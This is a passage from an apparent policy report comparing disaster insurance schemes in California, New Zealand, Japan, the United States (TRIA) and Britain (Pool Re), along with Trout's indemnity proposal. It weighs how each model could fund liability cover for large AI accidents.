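Because few homeowners buy cover, the authority can more easily promise to pay its claims. The Northridge earthquake did about $20 billion of damage to homes, but in a similar earthquake the authority would owe nothing to uninsured owners or for damage below the deductible. Its 1-in-350 standard therefore measures whether the fund can pay the claims it owes, and is a poor guide to how much of an earthquake's damage anyone would pay to repair.

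### New Zealand's guarantee

New Zealand's disaster insurance scheme automatically covers every home that has private insurance, or about 95 percent of homes. According to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* (2026), the Natural Hazards Commission (formerly the Earthquake Commission) pays for damage to a home up to NZ$300,000 plus tax, with an excess of NZ$500, and private insurers cover the rest. All owners pay the same levy rate. If the commission runs out of money, the state must pay what the commission owes, without limit.

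New Zealand's Earthquake Commission had more than NZ$6 billion in its fund when the Canterbury earthquakes began in 2010. The 2010 and 2011 earthquakes damaged about 180,000 homes, according to *Earthquake Commission* (2013), an inquiry into the repair programme. Those earthquakes and another in 2016 drained the fund. The commission also collected NZ$5 billion from reinsurers for Canterbury, which suggests that its own bill was very roughly NZ$11 billion. Homeowners' entitlements stayed the same as the fund shrank, because the Crown guaranteed them.

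But the guarantee did not make payment quick. At that time the public scheme paid the first NZ$100,000 of damage to a home after each earthquake, and private insurers paid the rest. More than 20,000 homes needed repairs costing more than that, so both the public scheme and a private insurer had to deal with each of them. Assessors also had to work out which earthquake had caused which damage, because the limit applied to each earthquake separately.

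RNZ's *EQC poorly prepared for Canterbury earthquakes* (2020) reports that a public inquiry led by Dame Silvia Cartwright, a former governor-general, found that the commission had been poorly prepared and had left people with a "deep mistrust of government". The inquiry also criticised faulty damage assessments, botched repairs, bad communication and an adversarial approach to disputes, according to the Otago Daily Times' *EQC rocked by quake report*. The commission's chair had already apologised.

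The Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tū Ake's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) counts 467 reopened Canterbury claims still open at the end of June 2025, more than 14 years after the February 2011 earthquake. In 2019 the government set up a separate programme to fund repairs for some Canterbury homeowners, and 1,017 of its applicants had returned to their homes by 2025. Canterbury is strong evidence that a pool with enough money can still fail its claimants if it lacks the staff and rules to settle claims on a large scale.

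The fund has not recovered. It held about NZ$800 million in June 2026, according to *NHC secures record reinsurance cover but taxpayer gap remains* (Rosanes, 2026). The commission's reinsurance starts to pay only when losses reach NZ$2.2 billion, so the Crown would now have to pay part of the cost of a fairly ordinary disaster.

| Part of the loss | Who pays, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| First NZ$0.8 billion | Natural Hazard Fund |
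| NZ$0.8 billion to NZ$2.2 billion | The Crown |
| NZ$2.2 billion to NZ$14.5 billion | Reinsurers and catastrophe bond investors |
| Above NZ$14.5 billion | The Crown |

Sources disagree on the upper limit of the cover. Rosanes reports NZ$12.3 billion of reinsurance, which would take the cover up to NZ$14.5 billion, but Artemis' *NZ Natural Hazards Commission renews record reinsurance tower, 20% increase to $12.3bn* (2026) puts the limit itself at NZ$12.3 billion. A very large earthquake could exceed either limit. New Zealand's central bank has modelled one that would cause NZ$62 billion of property damage, although the scheme would owe only part of that.

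### Japan's cap

Japan's government has reinsured private earthquake policies since 1966, two years after a damaging earthquake in Niigata. Insurers pass all their earthquake premiums to a joint company, Japan Earthquake Reinsurance. The company divides the premiums among itself, the insurers and the government in proportion to the losses each has agreed to bear. Insurers cover the smaller losses, and the government pays most of a very large one.

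Japan caps total earthquake insurance payouts for any one earthquake at ¥12 trillion, of which the state would pay up to ¥11.56 trillion, or 96 percent, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Outline of Japan's Earthquake Insurance System*. Parliament sets the state's limit every year, and the total cap has always been high enough to cover a repeat of the Great Kanto earthquake, which destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923. Claims from the Kobe earthquake of 1995 and the earthquake and tsunami of 2011 stayed below the cap.

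The state's ability to pay its share depends much more on taxing and borrowing than on premiums. Japan's government expects to collect ¥88 billion in premiums in the 2026 financial year, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Special Account for Earthquake Reinsurance*. At that rate, it would need about 130 years to collect enough to pay its maximum share for one earthquake.

Japan also limits its total payout by promising each household less. An earthquake policy covers 30 to 50 percent of the sum insured against fire, up to ¥50 million for a building. Insurers put each damaged building into one of four grades and pay 100, 60, 30 or 5 percent of the insured amount, rather than paying for itemised repairs. The grades are crude, because a small difference in damage can double the payment, but they leave much less to argue about than New Zealand's repairs did.

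For losses above the cap, the ministry says only that it believes the government would make every effort to respond, including by finding more money. Households cannot enforce this statement of intent.

### Victims or taxpayers

A capped pool pays valid claims only up to its capacity, so it can never owe more than it has. If a disaster produces $25 billion in valid claims and the pool's capacity is $20 billion, everyone receives 80 cents on the dollar, and the victims bear the other $5 billion. With a guarantee, taxpayers bear that $5 billion instead, but the total loss is the same.

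Each rule also affects how much a pool saves beforehand. In November 2025, New Zealand's government postponed a levy increase because of the cost of living, although its Treasury had recommended raising the levy from 16 to 24 cents per NZ$100 of cover. Ministers could do this without reducing anyone's cover because the government guarantees to pay any shortfall. California has no guarantee, so when it lowered its standard from 400 years to 350, its policyholders took on the extra risk. Few homeowners probably noticed the change, although the rating agency did.

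A cap may also be less firm in practice than in law. After a catastrophe, a government would find it hard to tell thousands of families that their pool had correctly paid them only half. Japan's ministry comes close to conceding this, and the US flood programme's debt to the Treasury shows that a scheme funded by premiums can end up depending on taxpayers. If a government is likely to pay eventually, it is better to say so in advance, when it can still charge for the promise and decide who will handle the claims.

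In an AI scheme the choice would also affect the firms that create the hazard. When New Zealand's taxpayers pay to rebuild a house after an earthquake, they don't relieve any company of liability, because no company caused the earthquake. A state guarantee behind AI developers' liability cover would also pay victims, but unless the state recovered the money, it would relieve developers of a cost they might have prevented. A cap raises the problem of consent. Californian homeowners chose their policy after a warning that it might not pay in full, while most victims of an AI accident would not have agreed to any such limit. If the pool can pay only part of their claims, there is a good case for letting them pursue the responsible developer for the rest.

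### An AI fund in its first years

An AI fund would start with no reserves. Suppose developers together paid $500 million a year against a 1 percent annual chance of a $50 billion accident. After five years the fund would hold $2.5 billion, ignoring interest. If the accident happened then, a capped fund with no other money would pay victims 5 cents on the dollar. Quadrupling the levy would raise that to 20 cents.

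Nobody knows whether the largest AI loss would come early. Developers and regulators have the least experience in the first years, but the possible harm might grow faster than the fund as systems become more powerful. Even a fund that starts with a lot of money can come under strain early. California's wildfire fund opened in 2019, and legislators worried about its long-term capacity after a single set of fires in January 2025, according to the minutes of the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025).

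To cover its early years, the California Earthquake Authority required insurers to pay at the start and promise more. Under the California Insurance Code's *Section 10089.15* (2022), it could not open until insurers had committed at least $700 million of a planned $1 billion in capital. It could also demand up to $5 billion more from them after an earthquake, though the law lowered this limit according to how much of the market took part. In 2004 these promises made up $3.6 billion of the authority's $6.7 billion capacity, according to Claims Journal's *Best Affirms Rating of California Earthquake Authority* (2004).

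Insurers' promises then shrank as the fund grew. The largest, for up to $3 billion, expired in December 2008, and its smaller replacement was designed to fall to zero in steps. Another falls once the authority's own capital passes $6 billion. By the end of 2022, these promises made up only 8 percent of capacity. An insurer can leave with a year's notice, but it doesn't get its capital back and still owes its share of earlier losses.

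The members' promise to pay when asked is the most useful part of the Californian design for a new AI fund, because it provides money before the fund has had time to save. The promise depends on whether the members can pay. California's insurers had other business, and state regulators supervised their finances. A large AI accident could bankrupt the developer that caused it and sharply reduce the value of the others just when the fund asked them for billions. An AI fund would therefore need some of the promised money in cash or bank guarantees, which would cost developers more than a promise alone.

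The fund could also borrow after the accident and repay the debt from later levies. At 5 percent interest over 20 years, a $50 billion loan would cost about $4 billion a year, eight times the levy in the example. Lenders might doubt that enough developers would remain to repay the loan and insist on a state guarantee. Taxpayers would then still carry the largest risk.

A small reserve is still useful. It can pay for accidents that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which are likely to be more common than catastrophes. It can bear the first layer of a larger loss, which makes reinsurance for the layers above cheaper. After a catastrophe, it can pay victims' urgent costs while courts decide who was responsible and the government arranges loans. With $2.5 billion, the fund in the example could not compensate victims for a $50 billion loss, but it could give 100,000 people $25,000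 each within weeks if it already had the staff and rules to do so.

A limited fund would also be harder to share fairly after an AI accident than after a California earthquake. The authority can estimate its losses within days because it knows where its insured houses are and how the ground shook. Claims from an AI accident might emerge over several years and depend on disputed questions of cause. If the fund used all its money to pay the first claims at 50 cents on the dollar and the claims then doubled, it would have nothing left for the later victims. To avoid this, it would have to hold money back, and the early victims would wait longer for their full share.

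Running out of money would create another problem if the law required developers to hold cover from the pool before they could operate. The California Earthquake Authority must stop issuing policies when it can no longer pay claims in full. If an AI pool followed the same rule, the government would have to decide within weeks of the accident whether to suspend the developers, waive the requirement or provide the cover itself.

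## A government backstop that collects after the event: terrorism insurance in the United States

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), the US Treasury promises to pay most of insurers' losses from a very large terrorist attack and charges them nothing for the promise. If it ever has to pay, it will recover some or all of the money afterwards through a surcharge on businesses' insurance. Because the scheme has no fund, it cannot run out of money the way an earthquake fund can. An AI scheme could copy this and offer large amounts of cover from its first day without any reserves.

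### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism, either explicitly or because they didn't exclude it, as Hemenway notes in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). Insurers normally charged nothing extra for this. The September 11 attacks cost them about $60 billion in today's money, according to a Congressional Research Service report excerpted in PolicySoup's *H.R. 7128 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

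Reinsurers withdrew first, excluding terrorism from most of the many contracts they renewed on 1 January 2002. That left ordinary insurers with a risk they could neither measure nor pass on, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafted the exclusion, and regulators in 45 states had approved it by early 2002. State law did not let insurers drop terrorism from workers' compensation, so an insurer that covered several employers in one office tower could still face claims from all of them after a single attack.

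AI exclusions are now passing through ISO and the same state regulators, but this time before any catastrophe.

Many lenders refused to finance large buildings without terrorism cover. The Real Estate Roundtable, which lobbies for property owners, counted more than $15 billion of delayed or cancelled projects. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002 as a three-year measure and has since renewed it four times.

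### Who pays after an attack

TRIA requires insurers that sell commercial property and casualty policies to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. Customers may turn it down (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). The Act excludes some kinds of insurance, including professional liability, which many claims over an AI system's mistakes would fall under.

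After an attack, the Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism, and can do so only if insured losses exceed $5 million. Federal money becomes available if insured losses from certified attacks pass $200 million in the year, a threshold called the programme trigger. Each insurer first pays its own losses up to a retention, equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of insurance that TRIA covers. Above that amount, the insurer pays 20 percent of its losses and the government pays 80 percent.

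Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums loses $1.2 billion in a certified attack. The insurer pays the first $200 million, its retention, by itself. Of the remaining $1 billion, the government pays $800 million and the insurer pays $200 million. The insurer therefore bears $400 million in total, a third of the loss.

TRIA also has an annual cap of $100 billion in insured losses. Once losses reach the cap, neither the government nor any insurer that has paid its full retention owes anything more. Policyholders bear the rest unless Congress votes to help them. Losses from an attack could plausibly exceed the cap. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite an estimate of more than $240 billion in losses from an attack on nuclear power plants that released a lot of radiation. If TRIA applied to all of that loss, policyholders would receive about 42 cents on the dollar.

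The government's share was larger at first. Congress reduced it in steps, some when it renewed the program and others scheduled in earlier legislation.

| | 2003 | 2007 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's retention, as a share of relevant premiums | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Federal share above the retention | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Programme trigger | None beyond the $5 million needed for certification | $100 million | $200 million |

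An AI backstop could follow the same course, starting with generous terms while insurers have little data and reducing the federal share later. The reduction was fairly painless for terrorism insurance because no attack interrupted it. If AI systems become more dangerous over the same years, insurers' share of the risk may rise faster than the table suggests.

### How the government gets its money back

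Recoupment is the recovery of government payments through later charges on policyholders. The Treasury must recoup its payments when the insurance industry's own share of the losses falls below a threshold, which is the average of all insurers' combined retentions over the previous three years. The threshold was about $41 billion for 2020 and changes with premiums. If total insured losses are below it, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of what it paid.

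In the example above, if no other insurer had a loss, the Treasury would have to collect $1.12 billion for the $800 million it paid. If relevant premiums across the country totaled $250 billion a year, a one-year surcharge of less than half a percent would raise that amount.

After a very large attack, the Treasury may have to recover only a small part of what the government pays. Suppose insured losses are $100 billion, the insurers affected have combined retentions of $30 billion, and the threshold is $50 billion. Insurers pay their $30 billion and a fifth of the remaining $70 billion, for a total of $44 billion. The government pays the other $56 billion. Insurers' share is $6 billion short of the threshold, so the Treasury must recover 140 percent of $6 billion, or $8.4 billion. It may also recover the remaining $47.6 billion, but the law limits this optional surcharge to 3 percent of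 premiums a year. At that rate, recovery would take more than six years.

The Treasury is therefore certain to recover the cost of a modest attack, plus 40 percent, but may never recover most of the cost of an enormous one. This is defensible because businesses would struggle to pay a heavy surcharge after an enormous attack. But it leaves taxpayers bearing the most extreme losses without having collected a premium for them.

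The Treasury may also have to recoup its money quickly. Under the current law, it must finish collecting the mandatory surcharges for any attack from the start of 2024 onwards by 30 September 2029. The deadline is the same however much it has to collect, so an attack in late 2027 would leave it less than two years. These dates help the programme look affordable in Congress's ten-year budget estimates. The estimate for this year's House bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), shows several billion dollars of extra spending but a deficit more than $1 billion lower, presumably because the government expects to collect more than it pays.

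### Who should pay the surcharge for AI

Every business that buys the covered kinds of insurance would pay TRIA's surcharge, even if it turned down terrorism cover. The owner of a warehouse in Nebraska would help pay for an attack on Manhattan. Most people would probably accept this, because terrorists attack a country and the owners of the buildings they target have done nothing wrong.

Such a surcharge is much harder to justify for AI. If a developer carelessly released a model that disabled a power grid, a surcharge on all commercial insurance would make bakeries and dentists pay for the developer's mistake. A surcharge on AI developers alone would be fairer, but there are few of them, the one responsible might be bankrupt, and the others would be paying for a competitor's carelessness. A charge on sales of AI services would raise money from many customers, but it too would treat careful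 and careless developers alike. Any of these would be easier to defend if the government first collected whatever the responsible developer could pay.

TRIA's 80 percent federal share would also weaken the incentive for safety. In the earlier example, a $100 million safety programme halved a 1 percent annual chance of a $50 billion accident. An insurer that covered all of the developer's liability would save $250 million a year in expected claims and could offer a discount large enough to pay for the programme. With a TRIA-style backstop and a small retention, the insurer would bear only about $10 billion of the loss. It would save $50 million a year, so it could justify a discount of at most half the programme's cost.

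That is still better than no insurance, under which the developer saved at most $20 million. But it means a government offering AI developers a backstop on TRIA's terms would have to create the missing incentive itself, through safety rules or a charge that varied with each developer's precautions.

### What the record shows

The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under TRIA. Representative Mike Flood, who sponsored this year's House bill, told the House that the programme had never had a claim. Nobody has used its payment process in the 24 years since Congress created it, so the evidence on TRIA is about how insurers and their customers behave before an attack.

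Terrorism cover became more common again. The broker Marsh found that 27 percent of its large American clients bought terrorism insurance for their property in 2003. The figure rose to 59 percent by 2006 and has mostly stayed near 60 percent since. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Congressional Research Service in 2019 and the Treasury in 2024 both credited the programme with a healthier private market. The Treasury runs the programme, so its assessment is not independent, but the rise in take-up is consistent with its conclusion.

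It is less clear how much of the recovery TRIA caused. The law required insurers to offer the cover, so we would expect it to be available. Prices also fell as the years passed without another attack on the scale of 2001, and the absence of such attacks would have drawn some insurers back without government help. Take-up kept rising while the federal share was shrinking.

Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, measured how share prices responded to 13 events during TRIA's passage through Congress. The effect was mostly negative in the industries that should have gained most, including banks, builders, property companies, transport firms and utilities. For property and casualty insurers it was neutral at best, since the law took away their right to refuse to cover terrorism.

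The paper suggests several reasons. TRIA may have displaced better private arrangements, and it did little about nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. It may also have made free federal aid after an attack less likely, which would lower the value of firms that had been counting on that aid. Share prices are a noisy measure, because investors may have expected each event or been reacting to other news. The result is still some evidence against the claim that large parts of the economy could not function without a backstop.

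Congress let TRIA expire at the end of 2014 and renewed it 12 days later, with little visible disruption. Nearly everyone expected the renewal, so the lapse is weak evidence of what would happen if the program ended permanently.

Some evidence suggests that free reinsurance makes insurers less careful. In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) found that insurers spread their terrorism cover less widely than their ordinary property cover. This may be partly because demand for terrorism cover comes mainly from big cities, but an insurer that had to bear the whole loss would have had a stronger reason to turn some of that business away.

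TRIA adds to the problem by basing an insurer's retention on its premiums rather than on how much it could lose. This matters most for captives, which are allowed to take part. A captive that collected $10 million in premiums and insured its owner's $1 billion building would have a retention of $2 million. If an attack destroyed the building, the captive would owe about $202 million and the government $798 million. A large insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums would owe $360 million for the same building.

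Under an AI backstop with TRIA's formula, a developer could pay its own captive insurer a small premium and pass nearly 80 percent of a large loss to the government. Tying the retention to the policy limit or the developer's revenue instead of the premium would close most of this loophole.

### The 2026 renewal

TRIA will expire on 31 December 2027 unless Congress extends it. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to the end of 2034 (Hemenway, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*, 2026). The Senate passed its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026).

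The House bill would also change certification. Once the Treasury started reviewing an attack, it would have 30 days to announce the review and another 90 to decide whether to certify the attack. If it lacked information, it could extend the review to one year after the damage. After the deadline, it could no longer certify it. From 2029, the minimum loss for certification would rise from $5 million to $10 million.

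Flood argued for the deadlines on the grounds that markets react badly to uncertainty. Under the current law, insurers and their customers could be left waiting indefinitely to learn whether federal money was coming. The House softened the timetable at the Treasury's request, according to APPA, the association of publicly owned electric utilities. The bill sets no deadline for starting a review, so the Treasury could still leave everyone waiting by not starting one.

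The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a proposed committee amendment that would have reduced the government's role by shortening the extension to five years and raising the programme trigger from $200 million to $250 million. The bill that the House passed includes neither change.

The Senate's version, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was simpler. As introduced in April, it only extended the programme and moved the recoupment deadlines back by seven years. After the Senate vote, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the two chambers still disagreed on key thresholds.

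House leaders scheduled a vote on the Senate's bill for Tuesday 8 December, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings* (2026). As of 7 December, the House had not voted. The procedure requires a two-thirds majority, which the June vote suggests the bill could easily get. If the House accepts the Senate's text unchanged, the bill will go to the president, probably without the new certification deadlines.

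The federal government has paid no claims under TRIA, so supporters of renewal often say that it has cost taxpayers nothing. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said that it had made possible nearly every large development in the country over 25 years "at no cost to the taxpayers". But the government's promise to pay up to 80 percent of losses above insurers' retentions is worth a great deal to insurers, and a private reinsurer would charge for it.

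### Copying the Treasury's yearly exercise

Carpenter and colleagues want the United States to copy a lesser-known part of the programme. Each year, in an exercise it calls the data call, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The first data call took place in 2016, and insurers have had to take part since 2017 unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of insurance. At least 90 percent of those required to respond do so.

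In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, they attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected, and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer works out its losses from property damage, disability claims and other costs, then divides the total into six categories, including the amount within its own retention, its share above that and the government's share. A data company combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees them.

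The exercise is useful mainly because it adds up losses across the industry. An insurer knows its own policies in one part of Virginia, but it can't see what its competitors and reinsurers would owe for the same explosion. The exercise does not estimate how likely an attack is, so it can't produce a premium alone. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises with fewer firms. Its 2023 round included 57, while more than 700 insurers seem to have answered the Treasury's data call in 2017. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

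Carpenter and colleagues propose the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes. They accept that such a catastrophe could be global and could set off others, so a scenario as specific as the Virginia one might miss most of the danger. But they argue that many AI catastrophes would still cause familiar kinds of damage. A blackout, for example, spoils food and stops factories whether a storm or an AI agent caused it. They also argue that asking professional underwriters for figures would calm exaggerated fears as well as expose real dangers.

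This is a good proposal, and it would be particularly useful for silent cover. If an insurer were asked what it would owe if a popular model corrupted its customers' accounts, it would have to read its policies and decide whether they applied. Many insurers have so far avoided making that decision.

However, insurers would find an AI data call harder to answer than the terrorism one. They can use the coordinates of an explosion to look up which insured buildings stand nearby, but they usually cannot tell which of their policyholders use a particular AI model. Many of their answers would be guesses until developers and cloud companies, which have that information, reported it to the government in some protected form, or insurers started collecting it from customers.

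Liability makes the calculation harder still. After an explosion, each property insurer pays for its own customer's building. After an AI accident, the total loss might be the same whoever is at fault, but which insurers owed it would depend on whether courts blamed the developer, the firm that built the product or the firm that used it. The government would need to specify the legal outcome in each scenario, and ideally model the same accident under two or three different outcomes.

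Carpenter and colleagues point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and that a thriving market exists now. This is encouraging, but the data call did not create that market. Most of the growth in take-up came a decade before the first data call, when insurers already had free federal reinsurance. A data call for AI would give insurers better information, but it would not increase the amount they can pay in claims.

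### Whether AI needs a backstop yet

CSIS goes further. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, introduced in stages, for correlated AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Its first recommendation is a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the confidential reporting system that pilots use. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on, because insurers cannot price losses without a record of them. It also wants state regulators to form a working group with the federal government on insurance exclusions, and it wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI companies' safety practices. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such organisations, funded the paper.

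CSIS describes the backstop as "Price-Anderson-style" in one place and "TRIA-style" in another, but the two designs differ. Price-Anderson, the American nuclear accident law, covers the liability of the plant operators that create the hazard and makes them contribute after an accident. TRIA mainly protects the businesses that terrorists attack, and spreads the cost over policyholders in general. A TRIA-style backstop would suit a pool for businesses that suffer losses when someone else's AI model fails. Price-Anderson is a closer match for developers' own liability, because it makes the industry that creates the hazard pay more of the cost.

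Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, law professors who specialise in insurance and accident law, argue that fears about insurers' ability to cover AI are exaggerated. A good deal of evidence supports their view. Most AI lawsuits so far concern copyright or other familiar harms, and insurers have covered new technologies before. CSIS itself reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and that Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they manage AI.

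CSIS cites figures from Testudo, an AI insurance company, showing that the total number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. It also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, while businesses are adopting AI much faster. It argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect forbidden.

The growth in lawsuits is weak evidence for a backstop because it starts from a very low number, and a thousand ordinary lawsuits are better evidence of a need for ordinary insurance than for a federal guarantee. The claim that uninsured activities are forbidden is also too strong, since about 40 percent of Marsh's large clients have no terrorism cover for their property and stay in business. The claim is more accurate where a lender or customer requires insurance, as with the building projects that stalled in 2002.

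CSIS's argument about correlated losses is stronger because it does not depend on how many insurers adopt exclusions. If one flaw in a widely used model produced $100 billion of valid claims, insurers would be in trouble because they had covered AI. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about nearly all AI losses, a backstop could still be useful for the few that remain.

The timing is harder to judge. If Congress waits until after a catastrophe, it will write the law in a hurry, with insurers withdrawing and developers threatening to close. It wrote TRIA in roughly those conditions, and insurers still get the federal reinsurance for free, though it was meant to be temporary. But if Congress promises the money now, insurers will have less reason to build up their own capacity, and GovAI's researchers think private coverage limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 without federal money.

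Preparing a law but leaving it inactive is a sensible compromise if the conditions for activating it are strict. Congress could, for instance, require evidence that developers had tried and failed to buy a certain amount of private cover. It could also set the retention and the surcharge before anyone knows which developer will need the money. An AI data call would help set those figures, and Congress could start one several years before it had to decide on the backstop.

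## Charging in advance for a government guarantee

A guarantee has a cost even in years when nobody claims on it. Suppose a government promises to pay whatever damages a developer with $2 billion in assets cannot, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that the developer causes $50 billion of harm. The promise then costs the government an average of $480 million a year. If it charges the developer $100 million a year, the other $380 million is a subsidy. HM Treasury's *Government as insurer of last resort* (2020) also defines the subsidy as the expected cost of a guarantee minus the fee, and proposes that departments budget for it. Under TRIA, the US government charges nothing in advance, so the whole expected cost is a subsidy, apart from whatever the Treasury recoups after an attack.

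A government can give the same subsidy without promising anything. The UK government's *Guidance for managing government's implicit liabilities* (2025) covers costs that ministers "may feel obliged" to meet for political or moral reasons, although no law or contract requires it. Britain put £137 billion into its banks after the 2008 financial crisis for such reasons. The guidance's formula for estimating such a liability is the probability of the event times its cost times the share the government would probably pay. If a government would pay half of the $48 billion that the developer could not, it already bears an expected cost of $240 million a year and collects no fee for it. The money would go to victims, but the developer benefits too, because people who expected to bear the loss themselves would probably demand stricter rules or more insurance.

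The guidance advises departments to pass such risks back to the private sector where they can. Otherwise, they may make the unspoken promise explicit and charge for it. Pool Re has done this for terrorism since 1993.

### Pool Re's layers and its fee

Reinsurers withdrew after the IRA's bombs in the City of London, leaving the British government with what the Treasury later called an unlimited implicit liability. Pool Re, a mutual owned by the more than 100 insurers that buy reinsurance from it, made that liability explicit and arranged for other parties' money to be used before the government's. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) gives the order in which it would pay for an attack.

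| Layer, from first to last | Amount at 31 March 2026 | Who provides the money |
|---|---|---|
| Retentions | £0.45 billion | Member insurers |
| First part of the fund | £0.45 billion | Pool Re |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | Investors |
| Reinsurance | £2.75 billion | Private reinsurers |
| Rest of the fund | £6.99 billion | Pool Re |
| Past fees | £2.37 billion | The Treasury, which would return them |
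| Everything above that | No limit | The Treasury, as a loan |

The layers below the loan add up to £13.1 billion. Pool Re describes the full amount as protection for taxpayers, but the Treasury already holds £2.37 billion of it in past fees, so losses of about £10.7 billion would use up the money from other payers.

The Treasury receives half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its surplus in return for its guarantee. In the year to March 2026 this came to £233 million, or 87 percent of the £267 million Pool Re earned in premiums. Pool Re could afford this because its investments earned £493 million, income that a new AI pool would not have. *Government guaranteed insurance against systemic risk* (2022), by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, makes a similar point about cyberattacks: Pool Re had nearly 30 years to build its reserves, but a new scheme might face a catastrophe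 much sooner.

Pool Re says it has paid £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993. In 2022 the OBR gave higher figures, £1.25 billion for 17 attacks, but the two organizations may be counting different things. Both say Pool Re has never used the guarantee.

The guarantee is a promise to lend, so Pool Re would have to repay the money. If an attack left it £20 billion short, repaying the Treasury would take 75 years at current premium levels, even if all the premiums went toward the loan and it carried no interest. Pool Re could raise its prices, but taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost.

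In its five-yearly review of the scheme, HM Treasury (2022) considered capping the guarantee at £30 billion or £100 billion. A cap would have forced Pool Re to sell less cover, or to sell policies that entitled each customer to a share of a limited fund. The Treasury worried that customers would find such policies hard to understand and would wait a long time for their money while the claims were added up. It kept the guarantee unlimited, on condition that Pool Re pass more risk back to private insurers.

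The Treasury has been less successful at setting the fee. For two decades it did not know whether it was charging enough. The Government Actuary's Department then estimated the losses from a one-in-200-year event and found that taxpayers were getting too little. The Treasury renegotiated the fee in 2014. According to Insurance Insider's *Government threatens to remove Pool Re guarantee*, the Treasury threatened to withdraw the guarantee unless Pool Re and its members accepted a major increase in the fee.

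Pool Re's own prices were also crude, because they depended on which of four geographical zones a building was in. In April 2025 it replaced this system with a single contract for each insurer's whole portfolio, priced with a more detailed model of what the insurer could lose. Insurers can now choose to keep more of the risk, and many have. Their combined retentions rose from £275 million to £452 million in 2025 and to £536 million in April 2026. Pool Re also now offers a discount to insurers that include terrorism cover in their standard policies for small businesses. About 95 percent of small businesses have no terrorism cover.

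More accurate premiums may persuade a landlord to install barriers, but they don't reduce the number of terrorists. A fee on AI developers would fall on the firms that create the hazard, so an accurate fee could make accidents less likely. But that fee would be harder to set, because Pool Re's modellers can study past attacks, while nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes.

### Trout's indemnity programme

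Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024, revised 2025) proposes a way to set such a fee. The law would first make AI developers solely liable for catastrophes caused by their models, whether or not they had been careless. Before training a model above a certain size, a developer would then have to buy an indemnity, under which the government would pay that liability. Size would be measured by the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

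Each year, a government agency would describe several possible disasters and estimate the harm each would do. It would then ask a large group of experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster was. In the simplest version, the fee for a training run would be the probability multiplied by the harm, and the fee schedule would stay fixed until the next survey.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would put their own money into the projects they wanted, and the government would add more to projects with several backers. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would receive a total of $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would encourage developers to support research that they would otherwise leave their competitors to fund.

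A fee paid in advance can deter a developer that could never pay for the accident, because the fee doesn't depend on what a court could collect afterwards. In the earlier example, a firm with $2 billion in assets turned down a $100 million safety programme that would have halved its risk, because the programme would reduce its own expected liability by only $10 million a year. An accurate fee would be $500 million a year without the programme and $250 million with it, so the firm would save more in fees than the programme costs.

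This matters most for losses too large for anyone to compensate. A rich country could borrow to pay for $50 billion of harm, and perhaps for $1 trillion, but no country could pay for the collapse of its own economy. Trout notes that governments are no more able than companies to pay damages for human extinction. For such risks, the indemnity has no value as insurance, and the fee is in effect a tax on dangerous activity.

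The tax would be extremely sensitive to the estimated probability of extinction. If the agency valued each of eight billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance would justify a tax of $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance would justify $80 million. The larger tax would stop nearly any developer, while the smaller would stop very few of the leading ones. Probably no group of experts could reliably tell these two probabilities apart.

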